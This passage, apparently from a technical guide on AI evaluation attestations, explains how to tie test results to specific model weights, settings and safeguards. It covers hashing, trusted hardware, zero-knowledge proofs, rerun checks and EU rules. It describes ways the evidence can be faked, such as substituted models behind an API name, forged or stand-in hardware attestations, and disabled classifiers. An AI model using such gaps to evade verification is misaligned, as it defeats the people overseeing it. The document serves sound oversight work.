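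The system prompt is already in the safeguard part of the record. The evaluator should also record any hints given in the questions, because they can decide the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking solved none of five simulated network attacks unaided, but occasionally solved two of them when OpenAI supplied a rough plan.

The evaluator should record the selected reasoning effort level, the date and the number of tokens the model used, because providers change what a level means. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI lowered two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026 and accidentally lowered a third, "Extended", which it restored on 4 February. An evaluator who tested with "Extended" on 9 January and again on 11 January would have recorded the same level for two different thinking times, but the token counts might have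 revealed the change.

Budgets limit tokens, time, money or turns. The security company Pattern Labs gave gpt-5-thinking 50 turns per hacking challenge, and the model solved none of the four hard ones. This result doesn't show whether it would have solved any with 500. The record should include the limit, how many items reached it, and whether the evaluator counted those items as failures. It should also include actual spending. ARC Prize has a policy of spending no more than $10,000 on a run, but the Astra runs in the table each cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

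The number of attempts can change a score even more. Many evaluators report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has c successes in n attempts, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved one of the network attacks once in 30 trials, and the same result gives a pass@1 of 3.3% and a pass@12 of 40%. In an earlier system card, the same product had failed all 16 trials, and OpenAI attributes the better result to the larger number of trials. This is plausible, because a model that succeeds on average once in 30 attempts would fail all 16 trials about 58% of the time.

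For K-rc2, the score of 84 out of 200 came from one attempt per question. With three attempts per question and credit for any correct answer, the expected score could range from 42%, if the model always got the same 84 questions right, to about 80%, if it had a 42% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. The danger threshold of 50% falls inside that range, so whoever sets the threshold has to specify the number of attempts. The evaluator should report the attempts, the successes and the scoring rule.

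### Parallel sampling and the missing o3-pro card

A provider can also use parallel sampling, which means running a model several times on one request and then selecting or combining the results. ChatGPT offered GPT-5 in this form as gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI describes as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for parallel computation at the time of use.

Because the model was the same, OpenAI considered its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro version and reran only the biological evaluations. It reran those because parallel computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near OpenAI's "High" danger threshold.

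The exception is sensible, and it shows the limits of the general argument. Identical weights make similar behaviour likely but don't guarantee it. If a model complies with a particular harmful request 2% of the time, a system that takes ten independent samples will get at least one harmful answer about 18% of the time. The system may still return a refusal, but if it selects the most detailed answer, it could return the harmful one. The strength of the proxy therefore depends on the selection method, which the evaluator should record along with the number of samples. If the developer won't disclose them, the evaluator can test the parallel version directly.

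OpenAI had relied on similar reasoning in June 2025, when it released o3-pro without a system card. It referred users to the o3 card because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that system cards are called that because the model is not all that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches coming, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results in the charts, since they would presumably be different.

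OpenAI's launch notes support the objection. OpenAI reported that o3-pro consistently beat o3 on academic tests and that expert reviewers preferred it in every category. The company had measured how the extra computation benefited customers, but it published no measurement of its effect on dangerous capabilities, so readers could not tell whether that effect was a concern.

The same gap appeared with GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author found no public safety evaluations of either. They had noticed the problem after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which they had mistakenly used instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and getting a much higher score than they expected. They later added that the Pro versions were probably scaffolding around the Thinking models, and that others had raised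 the issue before. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

### Tools, internet access and routing

Giving a model tools can change a test of the model alone into a test of the model and its software. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It keeps tools off by default in its own tests and declares any it enables. An evaluator should list each tool with its version and permissions, and say whether anyone designed the scaffold using the test items. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an experiment in which Claude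 Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

Internet access can raise a model's score legitimately or by letting it find the answers online. Search queries may also leak parts of a secret test, so ARC Prize disables web search. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI allowed browsing but blocked certain sites, used a classifier to flag cheating, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. The record should include the blocked sites, the date of access, and the number of runs the evaluator excluded.

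Routing can change which weights produce an answer. In ChatGPT, GPT-5's router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the need for tools, and the user's wording. OpenAI kept training the router on user behaviour, so the same question could go to a different model a month later. After a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered instead.

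An evaluator who types 200 questions into a chatbot could reach such a limit halfway through. The resulting error could overstate or understate the model's ability. In OpenAI's network attack tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice without help, while the larger gpt-5-thinking solved none. The safest course is to request one model directly through the API. An evaluator who wants to test the routed product should log which model gave each answer, or note that the product did not reveal it.

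### Fixing the record

Evaluators usually keep scaffold code in a version-control system such as Git, which identifies each saved state, or commit, by a hash. An attestation should give this identifier, because a description such as "our standard agent scaffold" could refer to any of hundreds of commits. The evaluator should commit the code before the test and run only that version. Git uses the SHA-1 hash function by default, and researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the attestation should also give a SHA-256 hash of the code archive.

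Even when run from the same commit, the scaffold may download newer versions of third-party packages, so the evaluator should save a list of exact package versions with the code. If another model grades the answers, the evaluator should also record that model's identifier and instructions.

The settings should be in one file that the scaffold reads when the test starts. ARC Prize creates such a file for each model, with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. For K-rc2 it might contain:

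| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Requested model | K-rc2, directly, with no router |
| Scaffold | Commit identifier and SHA-256 hash |
| System prompt | Full text |
| Reasoning effort and temperature | High; 1.0 |
| Limits per question | 32,000 output tokens; 10 minutes; reaching either limit counts as a failure |
| Attempts | 1, with no retry after a wrong answer |
| Parallel sampling | None, according to the developer |
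| Context | New conversation for each question |
| Tools and internet | None |

After the test, the evaluator hashes the settings file and the results file, puts both hashes in a short manifest and signs it. If someone later pairs the results with a different settings file, its hash won't match the one in the manifest. If the evaluator changes a setting during the test, the later results need a new settings file and a separate score. The evaluator should keep the secret questions in a different repository, so that others can inspect the scaffold without seeing them.

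The settings file shows what the evaluator requested, so the log should also record what the API returned, such as token counts, errors and any model name in the response. ARC Prize, for example, excluded Claude Opus 4.8's maximum-effort results on an older benchmark because API timeouts had prevented the model from finishing.

### Matching deployment or going beyond it

The right settings depend on the claim. If an attestation is about how a product treats its users, the system prompt, tools, context management and routing should match what users get. Extra effort or a special scaffold would make the result less relevant.

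A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs tests run at settings at least as strong as any that customers can buy, including parallel versions. Preferably the settings should be stronger, because an attacker can write a better scaffold or pay for more attempts. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than the API offered, but still called the results a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more.

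The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that increasing every setting does not always improve performance. An evaluator looking for the upper limit should therefore try several configurations and report them all. Sometimes a setting, most often internet access, has to be weaker than in the product because of the risk of leaks. This is acceptable if the attestation lists the exception, but a result with restricted internet access does not cover users who can search the web.

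The attestation should state why the evaluator chose the settings, because readers can't infer this from the values. "High" effort, for example, might be the product's default or the strongest level available. For K-rc2, the evaluator could write: "We chose these settings to measure the most K-rc2 can do, except that it had no tools or internet access." For a test of ordinary use, the statement would name the product, how it was accessed and the date on which the settings matched. If the developer later sells a "K-1 Pro" with parallel sampling, the K-rc2 statement will still be true of the March test, but those settings will no longer be as strong as what customers can buy.

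## Proving that the identified weights produced the results

A certificate for K-rc2 can contain the correct weight hash, safeguards and settings even if another model gave the answers. An evaluator who tests through the developer's API sees the answers but not the weights that produced them. Someone at the developer could have pointed the name K-rc2 at an older checkpoint by mistake, at a quantized copy to save money, or at a weaker model on purpose.

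Signing more of the log doesn't prove that the identified weights produced the results. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the operator's own software writes such records, so a record can be complete and correctly signed even if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter.

To show that the identified weights produced the results, the evaluator can take control of the weights, rely on a processor that signs a record of what it has loaded, or ask the developer for a mathematical proof.

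### Running the test on weights the evaluator controls

In the simplest method, the developer gives the encrypted model files to the evaluator or to a neutral host that both sides accept. The recipient decrypts the files on a machine that the developer can't reach, hashes them, and compares the result with the hash that the developer signed. It then loads the model from those same files and runs the test. Afterwards it hashes the files again, and the evaluator signs the hash together with the settings and results.

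The developer usually also supplies the software that runs the model, so the host has to check that too. The software could secretly forward the questions to another server or load an extra adapter. The host can prevent forwarding by disconnecting the machine from the network, and can detect an extra adapter by logging every file the software opens.

Readers then don't have to trust the developer about the weights, but they do have to trust the evaluator or host, since nobody else saw the files. The developer has to trust the host not to leak the weights, and many developers will refuse to share them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) treats model providers not sharing weights as a realistic constraint. The host also needs a lot of hardware, since a trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes, would fill at least 22 graphics processors (GPUs) with 94 gigabytes of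 memory each.

One compromise is to leave the weights at the developer's site and send the evaluator's staff there. The staff need to control the machine for the whole test, not just hash the files. None of these obstacles arise with an open-weight model, since anyone can download the files, hash them and run the test.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory in this area so that the machine's owner and its operating system can't read or change the contents. It can also issue a hardware attestation about what it has loaded there. Schnabl and colleagues use this to run a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. For a secret test this is a real advantage over an API, which sends every question to the developer's servers. Their procedure has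 five steps:

1. The protected area starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a hash of the image together with the public part of the key.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature with the hardware maker's public key, and check that the image is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the protected area and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with the test code and the questions.
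4. Software in the protected area decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated compartment that stops malicious code in either upload from tampering with the hashes.
5. The test code produces one overall score. The processor signs this score together with the hashes, and the signed statement goes into a public log.

A reader can then check the signature and compare the weight hash with the one in the certificate. The signature also has to cover the settings. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, sign a single hash of the model, the system prompt, the input and the output. The verifier first sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the signed statement must include so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

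The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype in a protected area of ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud service, where Llama-3.1-8B produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. They put the cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors without the protection and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems too low, because their own prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the protected area and $0.12 on the GPU give a ratio of about 48. They expected that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

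Duddu and He used such a GPU, an Nvidia H100, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hashing the weights took about a minute and had to happen only once. Hardware attestations then added between 0.02% and 0.18% to the running time. This percentage would probably be higher for a model on its own, because the running time of their system includes screening answers with a second model. It also excludes the slowdown from working in a protected area, which they put below 7% based on earlier benchmarks. They save time by combining the hashes of many results in a Merkle tree and signing only the root, so an evaluator could cover all 200 of K-rc2's answers with one hardware attestation.

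Protected hardware can also force the evaluator to test a different model. Schnabl and colleagues had to use a 4-bit copy of Llama because of memory limits. The copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the context size also differed. Their design quantizes the original model in a protected area and signs the hashes of both the original and the copy. This proves where the copy came from, but applying the copy's score to the original is still a carry-over claim. They also reported in 2025 that GPU protection did not extend across several GPUs, and a very large model would need more than one.

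Readers have to trust the hardware maker because every signature depends on its keys, and researchers keep finding attacks on this kind of hardware. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, from their threat model. An evaluator could repeat the test on hardware from two makers so readers can choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in either product could leak the weights or the questions.

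### When the processor signs a stand-in

Suppose K's developer writes the correct weight hash into a configuration file, and the processor measures and signs that file. The signature is genuine, but it proves only that the file contained the correct hash. The server could have loaded any weights.

Sokolov acknowledges that his experiment doesn't tie an outcome to any weights, because he didn't hash a model file. He used a software emulation of a security chip and put a made-up digest where a model file's hash would go. His checker accepted a fresh record, flagged one with a changed digest, and rejected both a replayed record and a forged outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a signature can tie an outcome to a digest.

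*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* allows the processor to measure either the weights or "a verifiable pointer to sealed weights". A pointer is enough if the measured program follows it, hashes the files it finds, and does not start if the hash is wrong. The program should hash the copy in protected memory that it is about to run, because someone could change the file on disk after the check but before loading. An evaluator who receives a hardware attestation should therefore ask which program computed the weight hash and which copy of the files it hashed.

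### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a calculation on secret weights gave a particular output without revealing the weights. Readers don't have to trust the evaluator or a hardware maker. They rely on the cryptography and, in some systems, on nobody having kept a secret number from the initial setup. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* applied the method to model tests in 2024:

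1. Software converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. A setup step creates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the test in the normal way and saves each input and output.
3. For each pair, the developer computes a proof that includes the output and the weight hash.
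4. The developer publishes all the proofs, or combines them into one proof that reveals only the final score.

The third step is the slow part, so the developer can give the answers immediately and the proofs later. An evaluator could also save effort by demanding proofs only for randomly chosen answers.

This system was too costly for any large model. The biggest language model in that work, a version of nanoGPT, had 250 thousand parameters. It needed a 219-gigabyte proving key and 2,781 seconds for each token it generated. Proving a single token for each of K-rc2's 200 questions would have taken more than six days, even with a model that small. Systems built for larger language models, including zkLLM from the same year, are much faster:

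| System | Model | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* | nanoGPT, 250 thousand parameters | 2,781 s per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s |
| VRMaaS | Reward model, 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 206 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | About 15 to 24 s per 1,000 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) worked with reward models, which read a text and return one score. Linking the calculation to the committed weights took about three-quarters of their 206 seconds, and checking a finished proof took at most 5.11 seconds. *Sable* (2026) does not yet hide the weights, but it reports that another system, FlashProve, hides them for a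 much larger model, taking 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter and token.

At that rate, proofs for a frontier model look more practical than they did in April 2026, when *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. If K uses 100 billion parameters for each token and every answer reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens, proving all 6.4 million tokens would take one GPU about four days. The true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher, because FlashProve's rate comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and attention (the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones) takes up far more of the work in longer texts. None of these papers reports a proof for a closed frontier model.

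*NanoZK* (2026) saves time by making a separate proof for each layer of the model, so many machines can work at once. The faster protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through the network. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but it checks only part of the calculation and discloses some of the weights.

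A proof can also be valid without being tied to the right weights. Liao and colleagues made a generic proof for two small models and then replaced the weight commitment in the accompanying record. The proof still passed because the commitment was not part of the statement it proved. It also passed after five other substitutions, including the reuse of an old result for a new request. Their own system rejected all six substitutions, but its proof begins after other software has turned the text into numbers. A provider could therefore prove the score of a different text from the one the customer sent.

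Another drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is that they hide a secret test's questions from the public but not from the developer, which needs them all to compute the proofs. The developer would also see the questions if the test were run through its API.

### Why a rerun can give different answers

An inspector who gets access to K-rc2's weights after the test could ask the model the same questions and compare the answers. Even an honest developer would probably fail a word-for-word comparison, because K-rc2's evaluator used a temperature of 1.0, at which the software picks each token at random from the likely candidates. The inspector can reproduce those choices only with the same sampling algorithm and the same seed, the number that starts the random generator.

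Rounding can cause differences in a model's output even without random choices. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

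*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check a recorded answer without letting one mismatch cause others. The inspector gives the model the question and the recorded answer together, and the model calculates its predictions for every position in one pass, basing each on the recorded text before it. The inspector then uses the recorded seed to pick a token from each prediction and counts the tokens that don't match the recorded answer.

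At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the inspector doesn't need a seed and only has to check that each recorded token was the model's first choice. *DiFR* (2025) recommends this method for spot checks, but warns that a dishonest provider could use the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. Outsiders can't run either check on a closed model, because both require the weights.

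The inspector still has to decide how many mismatches to tolerate. To set this limit, the inspector can run the genuine weights on several machines and count how often the tokens differ, then do the same with likely substitutes, such as a quantized copy or the previous checkpoint. Suppose honest reruns differ on 0.5% of tokens and the quantized copy on 3%. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, the inspector would expect about 100 mismatches from the genuine model and 600 from the copy, so a limit of 200 would separate them easily. If a substitute differs hardly more often than an honest rerun, no limit will separate the two, and the inspector should report that the check can't exclude that substitute. Comparing only the total scores would be a much weaker check, because a different checkpoint could also get 84 of the 200 questions right.

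Zero-knowledge systems have a related problem because they usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the results slightly. Liao and colleagues compared the two versions on 200 pairs of texts in each of 12 settings. The versions agreed on which text was better in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, with the most disagreement on long texts. Among other conditions, they accept a setting only if agreement is at least 97% and the average error in the score is at most 0.50. Their largest model failed on texts of 1,024 tokens, with 94% agreement and an average error of 2.33. Liao and colleagues chose these limits themselves, and an evaluator might need stricter ones near a danger threshold. A certificate based on such a proof should state that the score belongs to the converted model.

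### What is practical for a frontier model

For a frontier model today, the best option is usually for the evaluator's staff to hash the weights and run the test on a machine they control at the developer's site. This works on ordinary hardware with a model of any size, if the developer agrees. Hardware attestation is better if the evaluator also wants to hide the questions and the model fits on protected hardware, but the measured results here only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for the small classifiers around a frontier model than for the model itself.

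If the developer won't allow a full test on site, the evaluator can test through the API and ask for a shorter visit afterwards. During the visit, the staff hash the weights, choose 20 of the 200 answers at random, and check them token by token. If another model had produced 20 of the 200 answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. The check reveals no new questions to the developer, whose servers have already received them all.

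Often the evaluator will have none of this evidence. The attestation should then include a note next to the hash, such as "The developer supplied this hash. We did not confirm that these weights produced the answers." The evaluator should also keep the full answers, the seeds and the name of the sampling algorithm, and ask the developer to keep the weights, so that an inspector can make the comparison later.

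## Writing the identification clause and reviewing one

The evaluator of K-rc2, the fictional release candidate, can now write its certificate. Suppose it signs on 24 March, four days after the developer released K-1 and before anyone has rerun the test on K-1. A careless certificate might contain a single sentence about the model:

> We tested the developer's latest model and found it below the danger threshold.

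The evaluator could defend every word of this statement, but its wording is ambiguous. The "latest model" was K-rc2 on 2 March, the day of the test, but K-1 by 24 March, so most readers will think that the evaluator tested the model they can use. "Tested" could refer to any configuration, and the configuration matters because K-rc2 answered 6 of the 200 questions correctly with all its safeguards on and 84 with the classifiers off. "Below" could refer to the score alone or to the whole interval around it, and only the first is true of the helpful-only variant.

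A sound clause for the classifiers-off result is longer. Its full text runs down the left-hand column, with the hashes shortened.

| Wording | Who verified it | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "On 2 March 2026 we tested K-rc2, a checkpoint that the developer saved on 2026-02-26 at 18:40 UTC." | Evaluator: test date. Developer: name and time. | The result belongs to one checkpoint, about three weeks older than the release. |
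| "On 1 March the developer gave us a signed SHA-256 root for the weights, 7be1…04c9, computed by the method in Annex A." | Developer | The developer chose this value before it could know the score. Anyone who gets the files can check them against it. |
| "We used the developer's API and did not confirm that these weights produced the answers." | Nobody | Another model may have answered. |
| "The weights had refusal training. The developer switched off its classifiers, and all 12 of our trigger prompts got through." | Developer: training and switch. Evaluator: trigger prompts. | Classifier blocks probably do not explain the score. |
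| "We ran scaffold commit 4d0a…91e7 with the attached settings: high reasoning effort, one attempt per question, no tools or internet." | Evaluator | The result does not cover K-rc2 with tools or repeated attempts. |
| "K-rc2 answered 84 of 200 questions correctly (42%, 95% interval 35.2% to 48.8%) and refused 8." | Evaluator | With these settings, its success rate is below 50%. Without the refusals it might not be. |
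| "We also tested K-rc2 with all safeguards on (6 correct) and a helpful-only variant, K-rc2-ho (90 correct). We tested no other version." | Evaluator | The evaluator has disclosed its other results. The developer may have more. |
| "According to the developer, K-1 has different weights. We have not tested K-1 and make no claim about it." | Developer: the difference | The certificate gives no assurance about the product now on sale. |

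The developer will probably like the last row least, since K-1 is the model it sells. But when the evaluator later tested K-1, the interval around its score included the threshold, so it would have been wrong to certify K-1 as below the threshold in a certificate covering both models.

### How strongly a clause identifies the weights

The clauses below are ranked from weakest to strongest, with weaker clauses requiring the reader to take more on trust about the weights. This ranking does not come from any standard.

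1. Name only. The reader relies on the developer to have served the right checkpoint and never to have reused its name.
2. Hash supplied by the developer. The developer has committed itself to particular files, so an inspector could later expose a false value. The reader still has no independent evidence about the files or the run.
3. Hash computed by the evaluator. The reader knows that files with this hash existed, because the evaluator had them. If the test then went through an API, other weights could have answered.
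4. Hash tied to the run. The evaluator controlled the machine, a processor signed a record of the weights it had loaded, or the developer supplied a mathematical proof.

The K-rc2 clause is only one step up from the bottom. It is sound because its wording claims no more than that.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the two ends of this ordering. It rates self-reported evaluations as providing very little confidence on their own. For stronger evidence, it proposes using protected hardware to compare the tested model with the deployed one. It estimated that this method was one to four years away, and it notes that a version without such hardware would be easier to spoof. *Beyond Training* still classed cryptographically attestable evaluation results as a research problem in September 2026.

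The clause should name the identification method, because custody, hardware attestation and proofs require the reader to trust different people. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), hardware attestation gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A clause that relies on hardware attestation should therefore identify who ran the verifier and who held the keys.

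Even the strongest link covers only one run. Sokolov notes that a signed record can show that an outcome came from a particular machine state, but not that the model would produce it again. "K-rc2 answered 84 questions correctly" is therefore better wording than "K-rc2 answers 42% of such questions correctly", which also needs the interval.

The ordering also covers only the weights, so even a clause at the top of it needs a full account of the safeguards.

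### Keeping checkpoints and safeguards confidential

A developer may object to naming K-rc2 because competitors could infer that a release is close and that there was at least one earlier candidate. It may also object to describing its safeguards, because someone who knows which subjects a classifier screens can look for gaps.

A codename deals with the first objection. The certificate calls the checkpoint "Heron" and includes a salted commitment to the sentence "Heron is K-rc2, with weight hash 7be1…04c9". When the developer reveals the sentence and the salt, anyone can check that the codename has not been moved to a different checkpoint. Until then, the certificate should leave out the plain hash, because readers could use it to match Heron with any other document that contains the same hash.

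Until then, nobody outside can connect Heron with a product. The certificate should therefore set a disclosure date that applies even if the developer never releases the checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could reveal only the codenames that had reassuring results.

Salted commitments also work for a system prompt or a classifier's settings, but their timing matters. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the funding agency signs its list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy and stores the list in a public log, so it cannot quietly redefine the correct configuration later. K's developer could log its commitments before 2 March for the same reason.

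A commitment can't show that the hidden description is accurate or complete, so someone independent has to read it. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, share them with an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party. Under their STREAM standard, a developer loses no credit for the omission if it confirms that it shared the specific information and the third party provides an attestation about it.

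They say this may be necessary for jailbreak methods and some elicitation details. They don't mention the model version, but they let developers use a third-party statement wherever the developers reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest. Hiding a launch date is a weak public-interest reason, and it no longer applies after launch.

For jailbreak methods, a footnote in the standard asks only that the developer share the details with a third party. This is too weak by itself, since the recipient might file them unread. A useful statement describes what the third party did:

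> We received K-rc2's system prompt and classifier documentation on 4 March. Both match the commitments in the certificate. We did not test the classifiers.

A reader of this statement learns that the documents exist and that the developer has not replaced them. She still can't check whether the documentation describes the classifiers correctly, whether the institute would have noticed an omission, or whether K-1 has the same safeguards. Some facts should always stay public: whether the weights had refusal training, whether each classifier was on, and whether the result covers the release. These facts give an attacker little help, and the score is very hard to interpret without them.

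### Unreported versions and the Evaluation Cards checklist

A clause can identify K-rc2 perfectly and still mislead if another checkpoint had a less reassuring result. Suppose the developer had tested K-rc1 in February, it had scored 104 out of 200, and nobody had published the result. The certificate for K-rc2 would look the same.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a reporting checklist based on a review of 52 papers. The checklist covers unreported runs on earlier versions, results from versions other than the released model, caveats, cryptographic commitments and disclosure policy. Outsiders can rarely verify an answer about unreported runs, but a developer that signs "none" risks its reputation if the answer is false. The evaluator can answer only for its own tests, so the developer should sign a separate answer for the rest.

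The checklist goes with a public database that collects existing results and shows which details they omit. Among 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of them.

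The database combines records by mapping variants such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to a stable identifier. This makes results easier to find, but it can merge a fixed checkpoint with an alias, so a reviewer should check the original source for the exact name.

### Model versions in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission says providers of the most advanced models can rely on the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet their AI Act obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary. The full text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines "model" broadly. One model may have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the word refers to whichever versions the context requires.

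For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no mitigations. For comparisons between models, it means a single version. The broad meaning suits a regulator because a developer can't comply by assessing only its safest version. In a certificate, it would leave readers unsure which version the evaluator tested.

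Before release, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. It has to:

- describe the versions that the developer is releasing or using, with the differences in their mitigations and risks;
- compare test scores across versions and settings;
- include the system prompt;
- include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

The developer must update the report if a change materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. None of these provisions mentions a weight hash or an identifier fixed to one checkpoint, so a developer could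 probably comply by describing the model in words.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. For a European release, the AI Office could therefore be the third party that holds K-rc2's confidential details, but the Code does not require the Office to issue a statement for a certificate.

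For tests before release, the Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, including "as appropriate" to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of that model with the fewest mitigations. Neither provision obliges a developer to create a helpful-only version, so an attestation should state whether the evaluator received one and, if not, whether the developer refused or had none.

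Secret tests also get some protection, because the developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs from pre-release evaluations without the evaluators' express permission.

Both duties have an exemption, similar to a carry-over claim, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, find no more than minor increases in relevant benchmark scores, and know of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. One outside test of K-rc2 would not be enough to exempt K-1.

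### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask the questions in this order. If the first has no answer, the reviewer should return the clause to its author, because the other answers describe an unidentified model.

| Question | Wording that signals a fault |
|---|---|
| 1. Which single checkpoint did the evaluator test? | "The latest model", "the K family", "a version of K", or a product name alone |
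| 2. When did the test take place, and when did the evaluator get the hash? | "Recently", or a hash with no date |
| 3. Who computed the hash, from which files and by what method? | "The weights were hashed" |
| 4. What ties the hash to the answers? | "Cryptographically verified", with no account of what anyone verified |
| 5. Which safeguards were on, and how often did the model refuse? | "Standard safeguards", "safeguards disabled" |
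| 6. What were the scaffold, tools, effort and number of attempts? | "Our usual scaffold", "up to 42%" |
| 7. Which other versions and configurations did anyone test? | "Representative results", "selected runs" |
| 8. How does the checkpoint relate to the released model? | "Near-final", "nearly identical", "pre-release K-1" |
| 9. What did the developer withhold, who has read it, and when will it become public? | "Available on request", "independently reviewed" |
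| 10. Does the conclusion go beyond the test? | "K-1 is safe", "K lacks dangerous capabilities" |

A clause is especially suspect when it leaves out who acted. "The weights were verified" could mean that the evaluator hashed them on its own machine or that the developer vouched for them in an email.

The reviewer should ask the evaluator for a missing answer rather than infer it from the scores. Mowshowitz relied on the scores when reading the o1 card and wrongly concluded that METR had tested the final model. If the evaluator doesn't know the answer, the clause can record the gap, for example with "The developer did not tell us whether K-1 has the same weights." A stated gap is acceptable as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing fact.

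## Checking that the model now being served is the one attested

Suppose that in April the evaluator signs a second certificate, for K-1 itself, which got 96 of the 200 secret questions right. In June a customer starts building a product on K-1. The developer's API still accepts the name K-1 and returns it with every answer, but the customer wants to know whether the model behind the name is the one the certificate covers. She can't repeat the secret test and has no weight files to hash, but she can read what the developer publishes about its versions or compare K-1's current answers with answers from the time of the test.

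### What nine developers publish about their versions

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much an outsider can learn from public information. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts that run other companies' models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

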